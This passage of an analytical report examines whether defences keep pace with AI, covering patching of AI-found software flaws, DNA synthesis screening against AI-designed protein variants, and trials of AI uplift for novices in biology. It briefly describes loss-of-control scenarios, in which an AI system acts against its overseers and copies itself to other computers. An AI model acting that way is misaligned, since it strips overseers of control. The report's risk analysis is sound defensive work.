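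The baseline also reflects the defences of those years, because the success rates come largely from attacks on real targets. When estimating the effect of AI, experts are asked to consider which existing defences would still work against a more capable model. The estimates can therefore include AI weakening defences, but not defenders adding new ones. The researchers left new defences out because they believed attackers were adopting AI faster than defenders, and they say others could readily extend the models to include them.

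In the terms of the phishing example, they estimated b − a. That is reasonable over a short period, and the method is meant for roughly the next 12 months. It is harder to defend for one of the two levels of AI they considered, a future model that could solve every task in the benchmarks, because the estimate then pairs a future model with past defences, and the argument about adaptation is an objection to that pairing.

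The estimated damage with the best AI of the time was higher than the baseline in seven of the nine scenarios, with the largest proportional increase for amateur phishing. The researchers call these results illustrative and advise against basing decisions on the exact numbers. Nine human experts estimated the effects for only one scenario, ransomware attacks on small businesses, and a language model simulating five experts estimated the rest. Where both made estimates, the humans expected much larger increases, sometimes more than ten times as large. The choice of estimator could therefore matter as much as the choice between $5.0m and $0.5m in the phishing example.

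Leaving out new defences also makes the models harder to test. In the methodology paper, Murray and colleagues suggest that if a model predicted a tenfold rise in damage and the real figures showed no effect, this would be significant evidence against the model. But in the phishing example, a researcher who correctly predicted a sixfold rise under the old defences would see harm rise by only half. The prediction would look badly wrong even though it was right about the AI, because the keys had arrived in the meantime. Murray and colleagues also recognise that AI capabilities and attack statistics are changing at the same time, which makes it hard to attribute a trend to any particular level of AI. To test such a model fairly, researchers would need to track defences as well.

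Analysts can build improved defences into a baseline. *Statistical Scenario Modelling and Lookalike Distributions for Multi-Variate AI Risk* (2025) starts from a non-AI baseline that uses historical figures for every step of a process, then replaces the figures for the steps that AI takes over. An analyst could also replace figures to reflect improved defences. Jackson and colleagues describe a more ambitious approach using a Bayesian network, a diagram in which arrows run from causes to effects and each effect has a probability that depends on its causes. The network includes defences as separate causes, so an assessor could in principle set AI to "none" and defences to "current" and calculate (d) directly.

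Attackers and defenders respond to each other, which is hard to model. A standard Bayesian network can't contain loops, so unless it is extended, it can't represent a defence that prompts a new attack, which then prompts a new defence. The numbers for each defence would also have to come from experts or sparse data. These problems make R(capability, defences) hard to estimate, but a rolling baseline would have the same problems.

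### Risks with no pre-AI level

Some of the most serious risks have no pre-AI level to compare with. In a loss-of-control scenario, an AI system acts against the wishes of the people responsible for it and they can't stop it. The methodology paper notes in passing that such scenarios have no "baseline". They can't happen without AI, so R(no AI, defences) is zero whatever the defences are, and marginal risk relative to a world without AI equals total risk.

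Adaptation can still reduce this risk. For instance, better-secured computers would give a runaway system fewer places to copy itself. An assessor should count that when estimating the present danger, but it doesn't change the reference point, which was zero in 2023 and is still zero. Using a rolling baseline would change the measured increase in risk. If existing models carried a 2% chance of catastrophe and the next one raised it to 3%, the increase would be three percentage points relative to a world without AI, but only one relative to existing models.

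A baseline of zero also makes the risk harder to estimate, because there is no historical frequency to start from and no way to express the increase as a multiple. Murray and colleagues met this problem with attacks that nobody yet attempts, and they give the example of amateur hackers targeting the control systems of a uranium-processing plant. With no attackers or attempts in the baseline, someone has to choose absolute numbers for both. The researchers regard this as a different problem from estimating how much a known kind of attack will grow, and they say their approach would not work at all for entirely new threats.

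Regulators in other industries often set limits on total risk, without subtracting a baseline. Koessler and colleagues cite American aviation guidance, under which failures that would prevent a safe flight and landing should have a probability of no more than one in a billion per flight-hour. In the British nuclear industry, a risk of death to a member of the public is unacceptable above one in 10,000 per plant per year and broadly acceptable below one in a million. Koessler and colleagues think such limits are promising for AI, but because they consider current estimates of AI risk so unreliable, they recommend that companies use the limits mainly to help decide which capabilities should trigger extra protection.

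## Do software patches keep pace with AI-assisted hacking?

Adaptation has its best chance of keeping up with AI in cybersecurity, because a model that can find a security flaw for an attacker can also find it for the program's maintainers, who can then repair it. If society's response makes older risk estimates too high in any field, it should do so in this one.

Since April 2026, AI companies have given some of their strongest hacking models to defenders before the public and published large counts of the flaws these models found. The counts of fixed flaws are much smaller.

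### From discovery to installation

A security flaw, or vulnerability, is a mistake in a program that lets an outsider do something its owner never intended. A patch is a change to the program that removes the mistake. It takes five steps to get from an unknown flaw to a protected computer:

1. Discovery: a person or an AI model finds a possible flaw.
2. Triage: someone checks that the flaw is real and judges how serious it is.
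3. Disclosure: the finder reports it privately to the program's maintainers.
4. Patching: the maintainers write, test and release a fix.
5. Installation: the people who run the program update their copies.

A patch protects a hospital's computers only once the hospital installs it. Until then, they are as vulnerable as they were before anyone found the flaw. They may be in more danger, because attackers can learn about the flaw from the patch, and it remains in every copy that nobody has updated.

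Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) explains that people who find a software flaw conventionally keep it secret for 90 days, or until about 45 days after a patch comes out, to give users time to update. Some researchers think AI has made this convention useless. The Hacker News' *OpenAI Launches Daybreak for AI-Powered Vulnerability Detection and Patch Validation* (2026) quotes one of them, Himanshu Anand, who argues that researchers working independently now find the same flaw within weeks and that AI can turn a patch into an attack in half an hour.

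Installing a fix can take several rounds. Many programs contain copies of open-source code, which anyone may read and reuse, so the makers of those programs have to pass each fix on to their users. A flaw in ImageMagick, an image-processing program, can spread to 18 or more other packages, according to Help Net Security's *What the AI patch gap means for enterprise security* (2026).

### The growth in hacking ability

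The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, measures a model's hacking ability by how long a human expert would need to do the tasks it can complete. *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, which AISI published in May 2026, reports that the institute's estimate of how quickly this length doubles fell from eight months in November 2025 to 4.7 months by February 2026, for tasks that models complete 80% of the time.

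OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview then beat both trends. Anthropic had withheld Mythos Preview from the public because of its hacking ability. Both models succeeded so often on AISI's longest tasks that the tests could no longer measure their limits well. AISI could not tell whether the results marked a new, faster trend or an isolated jump.

AISI also runs simulated attacks on two company networks. A later version of Mythos Preview completed the first attack, which has 32 steps, in 6 of 10 attempts, and GPT-5.5 completed it in 3 of 10. Mythos Preview was also the first model to complete the second attack, which it did in 3 of 10 attempts. But these networks are small and undefended, and the model starts with a foothold inside. The results therefore show how capability has changed with almost no defences in place, but they can't show whether real defences have kept up.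 AISI plans to add active defences to its tests.

AI models have kept getting better at hacking since then. In November 2026, OpenAI released GPT-6 Cyber to a small group of vetted customers. According to ETV Bharat's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6 Cyber To Find And Fix Security Flaws* (2026), the model produced working exploits (demonstrations that an attacker could use a flaw) for 948 flaws in the Linux kernel, the core of an operating system that runs much of the internet. OpenAI's earlier GPT-5.6 Sol produced exploits for 166 with the same testing system. Both figures come from OpenAI.

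### A competition to repair software

The most controlled evidence on patching comes from the AI Cyber Challenge, a two-year competition run by DARPA, the American military's research agency, with its health counterpart, ARPA-H. Teams had to build AI systems that could find and patch software flaws without human help. Forty-two teams competed in the 2024 semifinal, and seven reached the final in August 2025.

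*SoK* (Zhang, Park and colleagues, 2026) describes the final's design. The systems ran unattended for around 143 hours, and each team had $85,000 to spend on computing and $50,000 on language-model credits. The organisers planted 63 flaws in code from 24 open-source projects. They wrote most of the flaws by hand, imitating past ones, so that the models could not simply recall an answer from their training data. A patch had to remove the flaw and leave the program working. It earned more points than a demonstration that the flaw existed, and a last-minute submission earned half as many points as an immediate one.

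According to DARPA's *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025), the seven finalist systems together found 54 of the 63 planted flaws (86%) and patched 43 (68%). In the semifinal a year earlier, the figures were 37% found and 25% patched. The finalists took an average of 45 minutes to submit a patch. They also found 18 real flaws that nobody had planted and supplied 11 patches for them.

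DARPA put the average cost at $152 per task. Its *AIxCC Main Stage Presentation* shows that this average covers every kind of successful task, including demonstrating a flaw or correctly judging someone else's report, as well as patching. The teams spent $359,000 in total, or about $8,300 for each planted flaw they patched, though the cost per flaw is somewhat inflated because seven systems were searching the same code. The presentation also shows that all 11 patches for real flaws were for programs written in Java. The systems patched none of the six real flaws they found in C, the language of most operating systems and many embedded devices.

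The competition stopped at the fourth step, so no maintainer had to find time to review the patches and nobody had to install them. DARPA then offered the finalists up to $1.4 million to find and fix flaws in important real software. Cybersecurity Dive reported that by March 2026 they had found 83 flaws in more than 30 projects and earned $830,000. So AI systems can write many good patches quickly and cheaply, but how many computers those patches make safer depends on whether maintainers review them and users install them.

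### Giving defenders the models first

Anthropic launched Project Glasswing in April 2026, giving about 50 organisations access to Mythos Preview to search their own software for flaws. In June, Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) announced access for about 150 more. In the first month or so, the original partners found more than 10,000 flaws that they or Anthropic rated high or critical in severity. Anthropic gave no total for how many the partners had fixed.

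Some organizations have used AI to fix many flaws. Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in one version of its Firefox browser while testing Mythos Preview, over ten times as many as it had found in an earlier version with a weaker model. Companies using Anthropic's Claude Security, which then ran on a publicly available model, patched over 2,100 flaws in three weeks. Anthropic attributes this speed largely to the companies repairing their own code.

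OpenAI reports larger numbers for a similar tool, Codex Security, which scanned more than 30,000 codebases between March and June 2026. OpenAI says human reviewers marked over 70,000 findings as fixed, and the tool automatically detected over 500,000 as fixed. A "finding" may be trivial, and outsiders can't check these counts, but even a small fraction of these fixes would be a lot of repair work.

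The picture is less encouraging in open-source software, where the maintainers are often volunteers. Anthropic has used its models to search more than 1,000 open-source projects. On a public dashboard, Anthropic (2026) gave the following counts for 2 November:

| Stage | Number of findings |
|---|---|
| Possible flaws found | 37,966 |
| Reviewed by outside security firms | 6,376 |
| Confirmed as real | 6,009 |
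| Reported to maintainers | 5,087 |
| Acknowledged by maintainers | 3,635 |
| Patched by maintainers | 629 |

Maintainers had patched about one in eight of the flaws Anthropic reported to them. Anthropic warns that even these patches may not be widely installed.

An earlier study by the security company Tuskira, which Help Net Security reported on in July, covered roughly the first nine weeks of reports. During that period, Anthropic reported about 25 flaws a day, while maintainers visibly repaired about 1.5. They had patched about 6% of the 1,596 flaws reported by then. That proportion has since doubled, but the number of reported flaws without a known patch has tripled, from about 1,500 to nearly 4,500.

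Both counts miss patches that maintainers release without announcing them. They also include false alarms, because Anthropic sent 3,225 of its 5,087 reports straight to maintainers without an outside review. Daniel Stenberg, who maintains the widely used download tool curl, received 45 reports. By early November he had examined 34 of them and found that 19 did not describe vulnerabilities, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (2026). He confirmed six as low-severity flaws and had not yet decided on the other nine, so about three-quarters of the reports he had settled were false alarms. If the same were true of every unreviewed report, maintainers would have patched about 24% of the real flaws reported to them, which is twice the headline rate but still leaves most of them unpatched.

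In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, the security expert Bruce Schneier found it strange that almost none of the flaws had a patch, and objected that Anthropic was asking for trust while withholding details. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) counted only 217 fixes, but that figure comes from Anthropic's public ledger, which lists fewer than a fifth of the findings.

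The German news site KIberblick disputed part of VulnCheck's reading in *Glasswing* (2026), pointing out that outsiders can measure only the open-source work. If Microsoft or Cisco finds a flaw in its own product and quietly patches it, the ledger doesn't show it. The public figures are therefore most informative about software whose maintainers have the least help, and could miss most of the adaptation at large companies.

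Open-source projects are short of people to fix flaws. Anthropic says that a serious flaw found by Mythos Preview takes two weeks to patch on average, and that some maintainers have asked it to report flaws more slowly. Anthropic has also confirmed many flaws that it hasn't had the capacity to report. In March 2026, HackerOne, a company that runs reward programs for finding flaws, paused its program for core internet software because flaws were being found faster than maintainers could deal with them.

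AI companies have offered help, much of it as access to their models. Anthropic has committed $35 million in credits to open-source security, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic will give defenders what its strongest model finds* (2026), and OpenAI has promised $1 billion of subsidised access over six months for essential services. More access will not help a maintainer who has too many reports to read unless the model also does some of the repairs. OpenAI has begun to try this by sending the Linux maintainers 304 critical findings with proposed patches, as CNA's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber with 'Critical' cybersecurity rating* reported in November. If the maintainers accept those patches much faster than they dealt with earlier reports, that would be good evidence that AI can speed up the fourth step as well as the first.

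### Do repairs leave less for the next model?

Software patches make an old risk estimate obsolete only if they remove flaws that attackers would otherwise have found and used. If attackers and defenders tend to find the same flaws, each patch probably removes one that attackers would have found. But if a program contains thousands of flaws and each searcher finds a different handful, defenders could fix hundreds without hindering an attacker.

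Some evidence suggests that different searchers find the same flaws. By November, Anthropic had marked around 1,650 of its findings as duplicates, up from two in September. VulnCheck considers this a failing of the project, because other people found the flaws while Anthropic's reports waited. The overlap partly supports the argument about adaptation, because it suggests that patching a flaw found by one model also deprives other models of it. But until the flaw is patched, the overlap also helps attackers. The increase is so sudden that part of it may come from a change in how Anthropic records duplicates.

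Some months after Mozilla fixed the 271 flaws in Firefox, OpenAI's researchers used GPT-6 Cyber to find 81 more that Mozilla classed as high-severity. An assessor who had tested GPT-6 Cyber on the 2023 version of Firefox would have overestimated the danger, because some of the flaws in that version had since been fixed. But the assessor would have underestimated it by assuming that the earlier repairs had left nothing serious to find. Every version of Firefox also adds new code, so the set of flaws keeps changing.

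### How long patches take to arrive

Attackers are exploiting flaws sooner than they used to. Gunnar Hellekson, a vice president at the software company Red Hat, told TechTarget in *Red Hat and IBM, Chainguard take on OSS security risk* that, by some measures, attackers now exploit a flaw an average of seven days before its maintainers or users know it exists. He estimated that Fortune 500 companies take over 40 days on average to patch a critical flaw.

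On those figures, a large company would be exposed for almost seven weeks. This estimate is rough because the first average covers only flaws that attackers exploit, and they never exploit most flaws. Red Hat was launching a joint project with IBM to supply companies with tested patches, so it had a commercial reason to stress the delay. Hellekson said his exploitation figure predated Mythos.

When attackers find a software flaw before defenders do, even installing the patch the moment it is released comes too late for the first victims. Defenders can protect those victims only by finding the flaw earlier. AI-assisted discovery can help them do that, so it could prevent some attacks that faster patch installation would not.

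Tuskira estimates that companies install a fix three to five months after a flaw is privately reported. For ordinary software, they spend two to six weeks of that time testing the patch, since a fix can break something else. The flaw is still secret for most of the wait, so the delay is dangerous mainly if an attacker discovers the flaw independently.

Jennifer Roberts, a director at ARPA-H, said in 2025 that healthcare organisations take 491 days on average to patch a flaw, compared with 60 to 90 days in other sectors, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *#DEFCON*. If the length of hacking task that models can complete keeps doubling at the rate AISI estimated in February 2026, it would grow about elevenfold in 491 days, but only by about a third to a half in 60 to 90 days. Risk need not rise in proportion to task length, but a defence that is fast enough in other sectors may fall far behind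 in healthcare.

Some equipment never gets a patch. Operators of critical infrastructure, such as power and water systems, often run customised machines and can barely test updates on them, if they can install them at all. New AI tools have been slow to reach these operators. Theori, which came third in DARPA's competition, had signed agreements with fewer than five of them when Cybersecurity Dive spoke to it in 2026. Its researcher Tyler Nighswander said that some didn't see how the AI would work on their systems, others thought their own staff were sufficient, and others couldn't get permission. The most successful partnership was between Trail of Bits, the runner-up, and the American health department, which together fixed many flaws in medical devices.

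### Whether attackers or defenders gain more

*Frontier AI's Impact on the Cybersecurity Landscape*, a 2025 survey of research, concluded that AI would probably help attackers more than defenders in the short term. It rated AI's effect on each step of attack and defence as not shown, shown only in research papers, seen in a few real cases, or widespread. Most AI-driven attacks on software were still confined to research, while attacks that deceive people were already happening on a large scale. Defenders used AI to detect threats but seldom to triage or repair flaws, and the survey rated AI's overall influence as smaller on defence than on attack. According to the survey, the balance could eventually favour defenders if they made a coordinated effort. Its recommendations included giving them early access to models.

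The finding about repair is already out of date. AI companies have since given defenders early access, and companies have used AI to fix thousands of flaws. The forecast has held up better. Although Anthropic has every reason to present its programme as a success, it warns that the safer future it expects will follow a risky period in which people find flaws quickly and patch them slowly.

Some later assessments are more hopeful about the short term. DARPA's director said after the 2025 final that the competition's systems would give defenders "a much-needed edge". The history of fuzzers, which Narayanan and Kapoor cite, also gives some grounds for optimism. VulnCheck doubts that the danger is as great as Anthropic suggested. It traced 442 publicly catalogued flaws to Anthropic's work, and attackers are known to have used two of them.

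VulnCheck's low count suggests that not every unpatched flaw leads to disaster. It doesn't show that attackers have gained little from AI, because it covers only flaws that Anthropic found and reported to maintainers, and attackers with capable models of their own would look for unreported ones. The count could be low because the flaws were never much use to attackers, in which case the original estimate of the danger was too high. Or maintainers could have patched the important flaws in time, in which case the estimate was right and adaptation worked.

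### Which targets have become safer?

Patching speed varies so much that the error in a pre-AI comparison that assumes 2023 defences depends on the target. The error is probably largest for browsers, cloud services and other products whose makers can search their own code for flaws, fix them and send the update to users automatically, because the comparison counts many flaws that no longer exist.

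Large companies are an intermediate case. Their suppliers are releasing more patches, but installing them can take weeks or months, and the old risk estimate remains accurate for each machine until it is updated. In open-source software maintained by volunteers, repairs have so far removed only a minority of the flaws that AI has found, so the old estimate probably overstates the risk only modestly. That overestimate could grow quickly if maintainers begin to accept AI-written patches in bulk.

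The estimate may be barely too high for hospitals, old industrial equipment and devices that nobody updates. It could even be too low, because each patch gives attackers a clue to a flaw that remains in the machines that will never receive it.

A single average for all these targets can mislead. Suppose a program runs on 900 office computers and 100 hospital devices, and a new model can break into any copy that lacks the latest patch. The offices install the patch within days, but the hospitals never do. The patch's coverage, the share of possible targets it protects, is 90%, so an estimate that ignores the patch overstates the number of vulnerable machines tenfold. But suppose a successful attack does $1,000 of damage on an office computer and $50,000 on a hospital device. The patch then reduces the possible damage from $5.9 million to $5.0 million, so the same estimate overstates the damage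 by only 18%.

Patches also don't stop attacks that need no software flaw, such as those that use a stolen password or trick an employee. In the risk models by Murray and colleagues, all four factors contributed to the increase in harm from AI. Patching mainly reduces one of them, the chance of success, and only for attacks that depend on a flaw somebody has fixed. Lowering every cyber estimate because Firefox had become safer would count protection that doesn't apply to most of these attacks.

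## Does biosecurity screening keep pace with AI models?

A software patch has to reach millions of computers before it protects everyone, whereas in biology a few hundred companies could provide much of the protection. Anyone who wants to build a virus from its genetic code almost always needs synthetic DNA, which companies make to order. According to IFP's *How to Secure the DNA Supply Chain* (2026), only about 200 companies worldwide sell it in pieces as long as a gene. If all of them refused dangerous orders, they would protect even people who had never heard of them. Staff at Sentinel Bio, which funds biosecurity projects, including some that the guide recommends, wrote the guide.

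### How companies screen orders

A customer sends a DNA synthesis company a sequence as a text file, and the company turns it into physical DNA. In *It's Not Safe to Leave Biosecurity to the Honor System*, Gammack describes the usual checks from inside the industry. Software first compares the order with the sequences of known pathogens and toxins. If it finds a worrying match, staff look into the customer, the institution and the intended use before deciding whether to make the DNA.

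Comparing sequences is cheap, and some of the software is free. Checking customers costs more because someone has to look through publications, employers and sanctions lists. IFP cites a study in which AI-assisted checks cost $1.18 per customer, compared with $14.04 for a human reviewer, and were at least as accurate.

Screening can stop a sale, deter people from trying, and leave a record for the police. According to IFP, deterrence and records do at least as much good as refusals. In Bernardi and colleagues' scheme, screening is mainly avoidance because it makes a harmful use harder to attempt. It doesn't stop people from obtaining pathogens in other ways or limit an outbreak that has already begun, and it works best on threats that resemble known ones.

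Nobody has a good measure of how many attacks screening has prevented. There is no known case of anyone using synthetic DNA to build a biological weapon, so researchers have no incident statistics like those for phishing or ransomware and have to test the screening itself.

### The 2025 repair

The clearest case of people revising a biological defence in response to AI comes from a team led by Microsoft researchers. DNA carries the instructions for making proteins. AI design tools can propose versions of a protein that differ from the original but might do the same job. Screening software that looks for resemblance to known dangerous proteins could miss one redesigned this way.

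In *Strengthening nucleic acid biosecurity screening against generative protein design tools*, Wittmann, Alexanian and colleagues (2025) generated more than 75,000 variants of known dangerous proteins on a computer and submitted them to four commercial screening systems, according to heise online's *Study*. The systems missed thousands of them, according to Microsoft's summary. The team then worked with the software suppliers to write and deploy updates. In a second trial, the updated systems caught 97% of the most dangerous sequences, according to the trade publication GlobalSpec.

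The repair was quick by the standards of public policy. IFP dates the design tools to around 2023, and the suppliers had updated their software by the time the study appeared in October 2025. The repair was finished less than three years after the tools appeared, and it took only part of that time.

An assessor who still used detection rates from before the update would now overstate the risk from AI-designed variants. But the update mostly restored protection that AI had weakened. Suppose, with invented numbers, that screening caught 98 of every 100 dangerous orders before AI design tools existed, 60 once they were available, and 97 after the update. An estimate based on the screening in place before the update would show 38 more orders getting through than before AI, while one based on current screening would show one more.

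The original gap may also have been less dangerous than the number of missed variants suggests. The sequences were computer predictions, and nobody knows how well most of the proteins would work. IFP says that in laboratory tests on a few harmless proteins rewritten in a similar way, the new versions did not reliably keep their function. If most of the missed variants would have been useless to an attacker, the update also removed less risk than their number suggests.

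Future design tools could reopen the gap. One scientist quoted by the Science Media Centre, a British press office for science, says that predicting which synthetic proteins might become a concern remains a significant challenge. Improved screening software also helps only if companies use it. IFP considers AI-enabled evasion less urgent than getting more companies to screen at all.

### The share of companies that screen

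People often say that about 80% of the gene synthesis market screens its orders, but that figure is much older than modern AI. In 2009, five companies founded the International Gene Synthesis Consortium, whose members agree to screen orders and customers. The five companies claimed about 80% of the world's gene synthesis capacity, according to Bionity's *World's Top Gene Synthesis Companies Establish Tough Biosecurity Screening Protocol* (2009). On an undated page, the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), a non-profit security group, estimates that the consortium's members hold 80% of the market and infers that about one order in five goes unscreened.

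The share of orders that are screened can differ from the share of companies that screen. If 20 large companies took 80% of all orders and screened every one, while the other 180 never screened, screening would cover 80% of orders but only 10% of companies. The market share describes what happens to a typical order, and most orders come from honest scientists. To estimate risk, an assessor needs to know what would happen to a malicious order, and the person placing it may choose a supplier differently from a typical customer.

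IFP wants more than 80% of companies to screen both orders and customers by 2030. *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain* (Monrad et al., 2026) still listed this as a goal in November 2026. The Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security (2025) wrote that many American suppliers screen voluntarily, but that some American suppliers and many foreign ones do not, to save money. Some companies that do screen do it badly. IFP refers to several studies, most of them unpublished, in which researchers tested the industry's defences and found them inadequate against a determined buyer.

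Better screening software can't stop dangerous orders placed with companies that don't use it. Suppose 80% of dangerous orders go to companies that screen, and their software catches 97% of those. Screening then stops 77.6% of all dangerous orders. Perfect software would raise this only to 80%, whereas the existing software would stop 92% if 95% of dangerous orders went to companies that screen.

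That calculation treats each order as a single random event. Sentinel Bio and the biosecurity expert Rocco Casagrande built a more realistic model, in which an attacker might be deterred before ordering, be refused, be reported to the police, or try again. In this model, patchy screening has almost no benefit. Raising coverage from 10% to 20% makes little difference, and the benefit grows rapidly only once coverage passes 50% to 60%. An assessor who assumes that half the coverage provides half the benefit would therefore overestimate the effect of screening.

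The results of IFP's model depend on attackers being unsure which companies screen. IFP cites LoJack, a hidden radio transmitter for tracking stolen cars, as evidence that incomplete protection can still deter people. Theft fell sharply in American cities that introduced it, although fewer than 2% of cars had one. The comparison is a little too encouraging, because a professional thief steals many cars and will probably take one with a transmitter eventually, while someone planning a single attack may need only one successful order. IFP's model predicts much less benefit from low coverage than the LoJack example suggests.

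### The law in late 2026

On 5 November 2026, the White House issued a national policy on DNA screening, replacing a 2024 framework. Anyone who receives federal money for life-science research will have to buy synthetic DNA, and the machines that make it, from certified suppliers. To be certified, suppliers must screen orders with software verified by the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), check their customers, report suspicious orders and keep records for at least eight years. Buyers who break the rules can lose their funding and be barred from receiving more for up to five years.

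The policy's biggest improvement is that NIST will test suppliers, who vouched for their own screening under the 2024 framework. But the policy takes full effect only in October 2027, and NIST's work depends on funding. The policy also applies only to federally funded buyers (NTI, *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?*). Suppliers with both federal and private customers may decide to screen everyone, but they don't have to. A future administration could also revise the policy.

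Drew Endy of Stanford University welcomed the move from voluntary to verified screening as real progress, according to *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (王, 2026), a Chinese report based on a *Science* article. Kevin Esvelt of MIT said the change would make DNA harder to misuse, but he wants companies to screen all their customers.

A Senate bill introduced in January 2026, S. 3741, would direct the Secretary of Commerce to require gene synthesis companies to screen their orders and customers, according to National Law Review's *Senate Bill Would Establish Federal Biotechnology Security Framework* (2026). A similar House bill, H.R. 10197, followed. In mid-November, NTI was still urging Congress to combine the two bills and pass the result.

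Even a rule with a set start date may not change practice on that date. From 13 October 2026, a federal standard was to require companies to catch sequences that are dangerous because of what they do, even if they don't resemble anything on a government list. Wittmann and colleagues had worked on this problem. But eleven days before the deadline, Ram (2026) wrote in *New DNA Screening Standard Has No Clear Playbook* that the government had not yet published the guidance it had promised on how to apply the standard.

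The European Union has no binding screening rule yet either. The European Commission proposed a Biotech Act, made up of a regulation and a directive, in late 2025. IFP describes the Act as largely deregulatory but says screening is one of its core security provisions. Ministers agreed on the directive in June 2026, according to Euronews' *EU ministers reach consensus on Biotech Act directive* (2026). The Act was still going through the European Parliament in September, according to Hospodářské noviny's *Biotech Act má zastavit odliv firem z Evropy*. OTS's *EU-Ausschuss des Bundesrats* (2026) reported that a committee of Austria's upper house was debating it in October.

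The UK government made mandatory screening a priority in its 2025 biological security strategy, but IFP's June 2026 account describes no mandate in force. The account cites a British cost-benefit study which estimated that every £1 spent on mandatory screening would bring £3.50 in benefits, mainly by preventing pandemics. This gives the government a good economic case for a mandate, but a mandate can't reduce risk until it takes effect.

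American rules may affect foreign companies before their own governments act. *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point* (Hopkins, 2026) argues that access to the American market could spread screening without an international agreement. IFP reports at least one example: a German supplier adopted a better screening tool because its customers wanted to qualify for American research grants. An assessor could count that improvement now, even though Europe's law is unfinished, but would have to find out which other suppliers had done the same.

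### What the laboratory trial measured

Screening affects whether someone can buy the materials for an attack, while an AI model might help them with the laboratory work. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest public trial of such help. The trial gave 153 people with little or no laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates, eight weeks to attempt five tasks that together modelled the process of making a virus from a known genetic sequence.

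The researchers randomly assigned 77 people to use AI models as well as the internet, and 76 to use the internet alone. The main measure was how many people completed the three core tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing a virus. Four people in the AI group (5.2%) succeeded, compared with five in the internet group (6.6%). This difference is far too small to show that AI made people less likely to succeed.

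With so few successes, the trial could easily have missed a real benefit. The researchers had expected success rates of 40.4% with AI and 18.8% without. At the rates they saw, they had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. The AI group did better on four of the five tasks and got further through the procedures. In an analysis devised after the trial, Hong and colleagues pooled the tasks and estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. So AI might have hindered people slightly or more than doubled their success rate, but a tenfold increase would be hard to reconcile with the results.

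The researchers had to build their pre-AI baseline, the internet-only group, by blocking chatbots and even the AI summaries in search engines. Four of the 76 people later said they had occasionally used AI anyway, but excluding them didn't change the conclusions. The group had the websites, videos and equipment of 2025, so it represents the present world without AI rather than the world before chatbots. Anthropic's reference point for novel weapons, by contrast, allows the use of the best AI models of 2023.

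The trial measured capability with most defences absent. Participants worked in a fully equipped laboratory and chose their materials from a stock list, so they never had to order DNA from a company that might refuse. The AI models ran without their safety classifiers, which are filters that block dangerous requests. The small uplift is therefore not evidence that society has adapted, because neither screening nor any other outside defence could have affected it.

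An assessor can combine the trial with a separate estimate for screening. Suppose 6% of would-be attackers could do the laboratory work without AI and 8% could do it with AI. The ratio between these rates is close to the one Hong and colleagues' pooled model gives for the three core tasks. Without screening, AI adds two percentage points to the success rate. If screening stops three-quarters of both groups from getting the materials, their success rates fall to 1.5% and 2%, and AI adds half a percentage point. As in the phishing example, the ratio stays the same, though it would rise if AI also helped people get past screening.

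The study's AI models quickly became outdated. They were the best available in mid-2025, and the AI group gained access to two newly released ones during the eight weeks. According to a November 2026 listing in Homeland Security News Wire's *A Startup Wants to Fight AI Bioweapons with AI*, a later analysis of the participants' conversations found that the models had often given incorrect advice. If wrong answers held participants back, and not just the difficulty of learning practical skills from text, better models could provide more uplift even if the way novices learn stays the same.

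A second trial, published in February 2026, had a very different result. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) also compared novices who had AI models with novices who had only the internet, but it used computer-based tasks. The AI group was 4.16 times as accurate, and on three of four tests it beat experts who had only the internet. The difference in tasks probably explains much of the gap between the two trials' results. The choice of baseline can't explain it, because both trials used a pre-AI baseline.

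No comparable laboratory trial with 2026 models appears to have been published by November 2026. Writers at IFP, which helped to fund the trial by Hong and colleagues, predicted that it would probably be the last of its kind to find no substantial effect. Researchers who test newer models could include another internet-only group to measure directly how uplift has changed.

### Vaccines, protective equipment and surveillance

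Suppliers can update screening software at many companies without changing anyone's laboratory. Defences against an outbreak take much longer, because people have to make, distribute and use physical things. Disease surveillance needs laboratories that regularly test samples from patients or sewage, and a government that acts on the results. Masks have to be in stock and fit the people who need them. Vaccine makers have to develop and test a product, get it approved and persuade people to take it.

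IFP's authors expect developing and deploying such countermeasures to take years, even if AI speeds up the research. The COVID-19 vaccine rollout was the fastest in history, yet low-income countries waited more than two years for adequate coverage. The authors think most people would again have to stay at home and wait if an attack came soon. They see screening largely as a way to gain time for these slower defences.

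王 reports that Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins University also considers screening necessary but only one tool among many. She wants more money for vaccines and hospital preparedness, which would help against both natural and deliberate pandemics and so would be valuable even if AI adds little risk. But an assessor shouldn't count a vaccine factory built because of COVID-19 as a response to AI, just as they shouldn't count security keys that companies would have bought anyway.

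An assessor has to credit screening separately from vaccines and hospital beds, because screening might prevent an attack, while vaccines and hospital beds reduce deaths if one happens.

### Crediting partial screening

Voluntary screening deserves credit in a baseline, even if some companies don't do it, because a company that chooses to refuse a dangerous order provides as much protection as one that is legally required to. But voluntary screening is easier to abandon. Gammack describes the system as largely based on honour and points out that companies that skip the checks may win the order. Assessors who credit voluntary screening should therefore expect to revise the baseline if prices fall or a large supplier changes its policy.

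The consortium began screening in 2009, so any baseline from 2023 should already include most of this protection. Of the later changes, the software updates count as new protection where suppliers have installed them. The American policy of November 2026 counts to the extent that suppliers have already improved their checks in response, and it will count for more once NIST has tested those checks. The bills in Congress and the European proposal should not count yet, except where companies have changed their behaviour in anticipation.

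How much credit screening deserves also depends on the attacker. A novice who must buy DNA and doesn't know which companies screen may give up at the first refusal. A patient, well-funded group is more likely to look for weak points, so the share of orders that companies screen is a poor guide to its chances. Anthropic's threshold for novel weapons concerns such groups, and a developer shouldn't lower its risk estimate for them because of evidence about novices.

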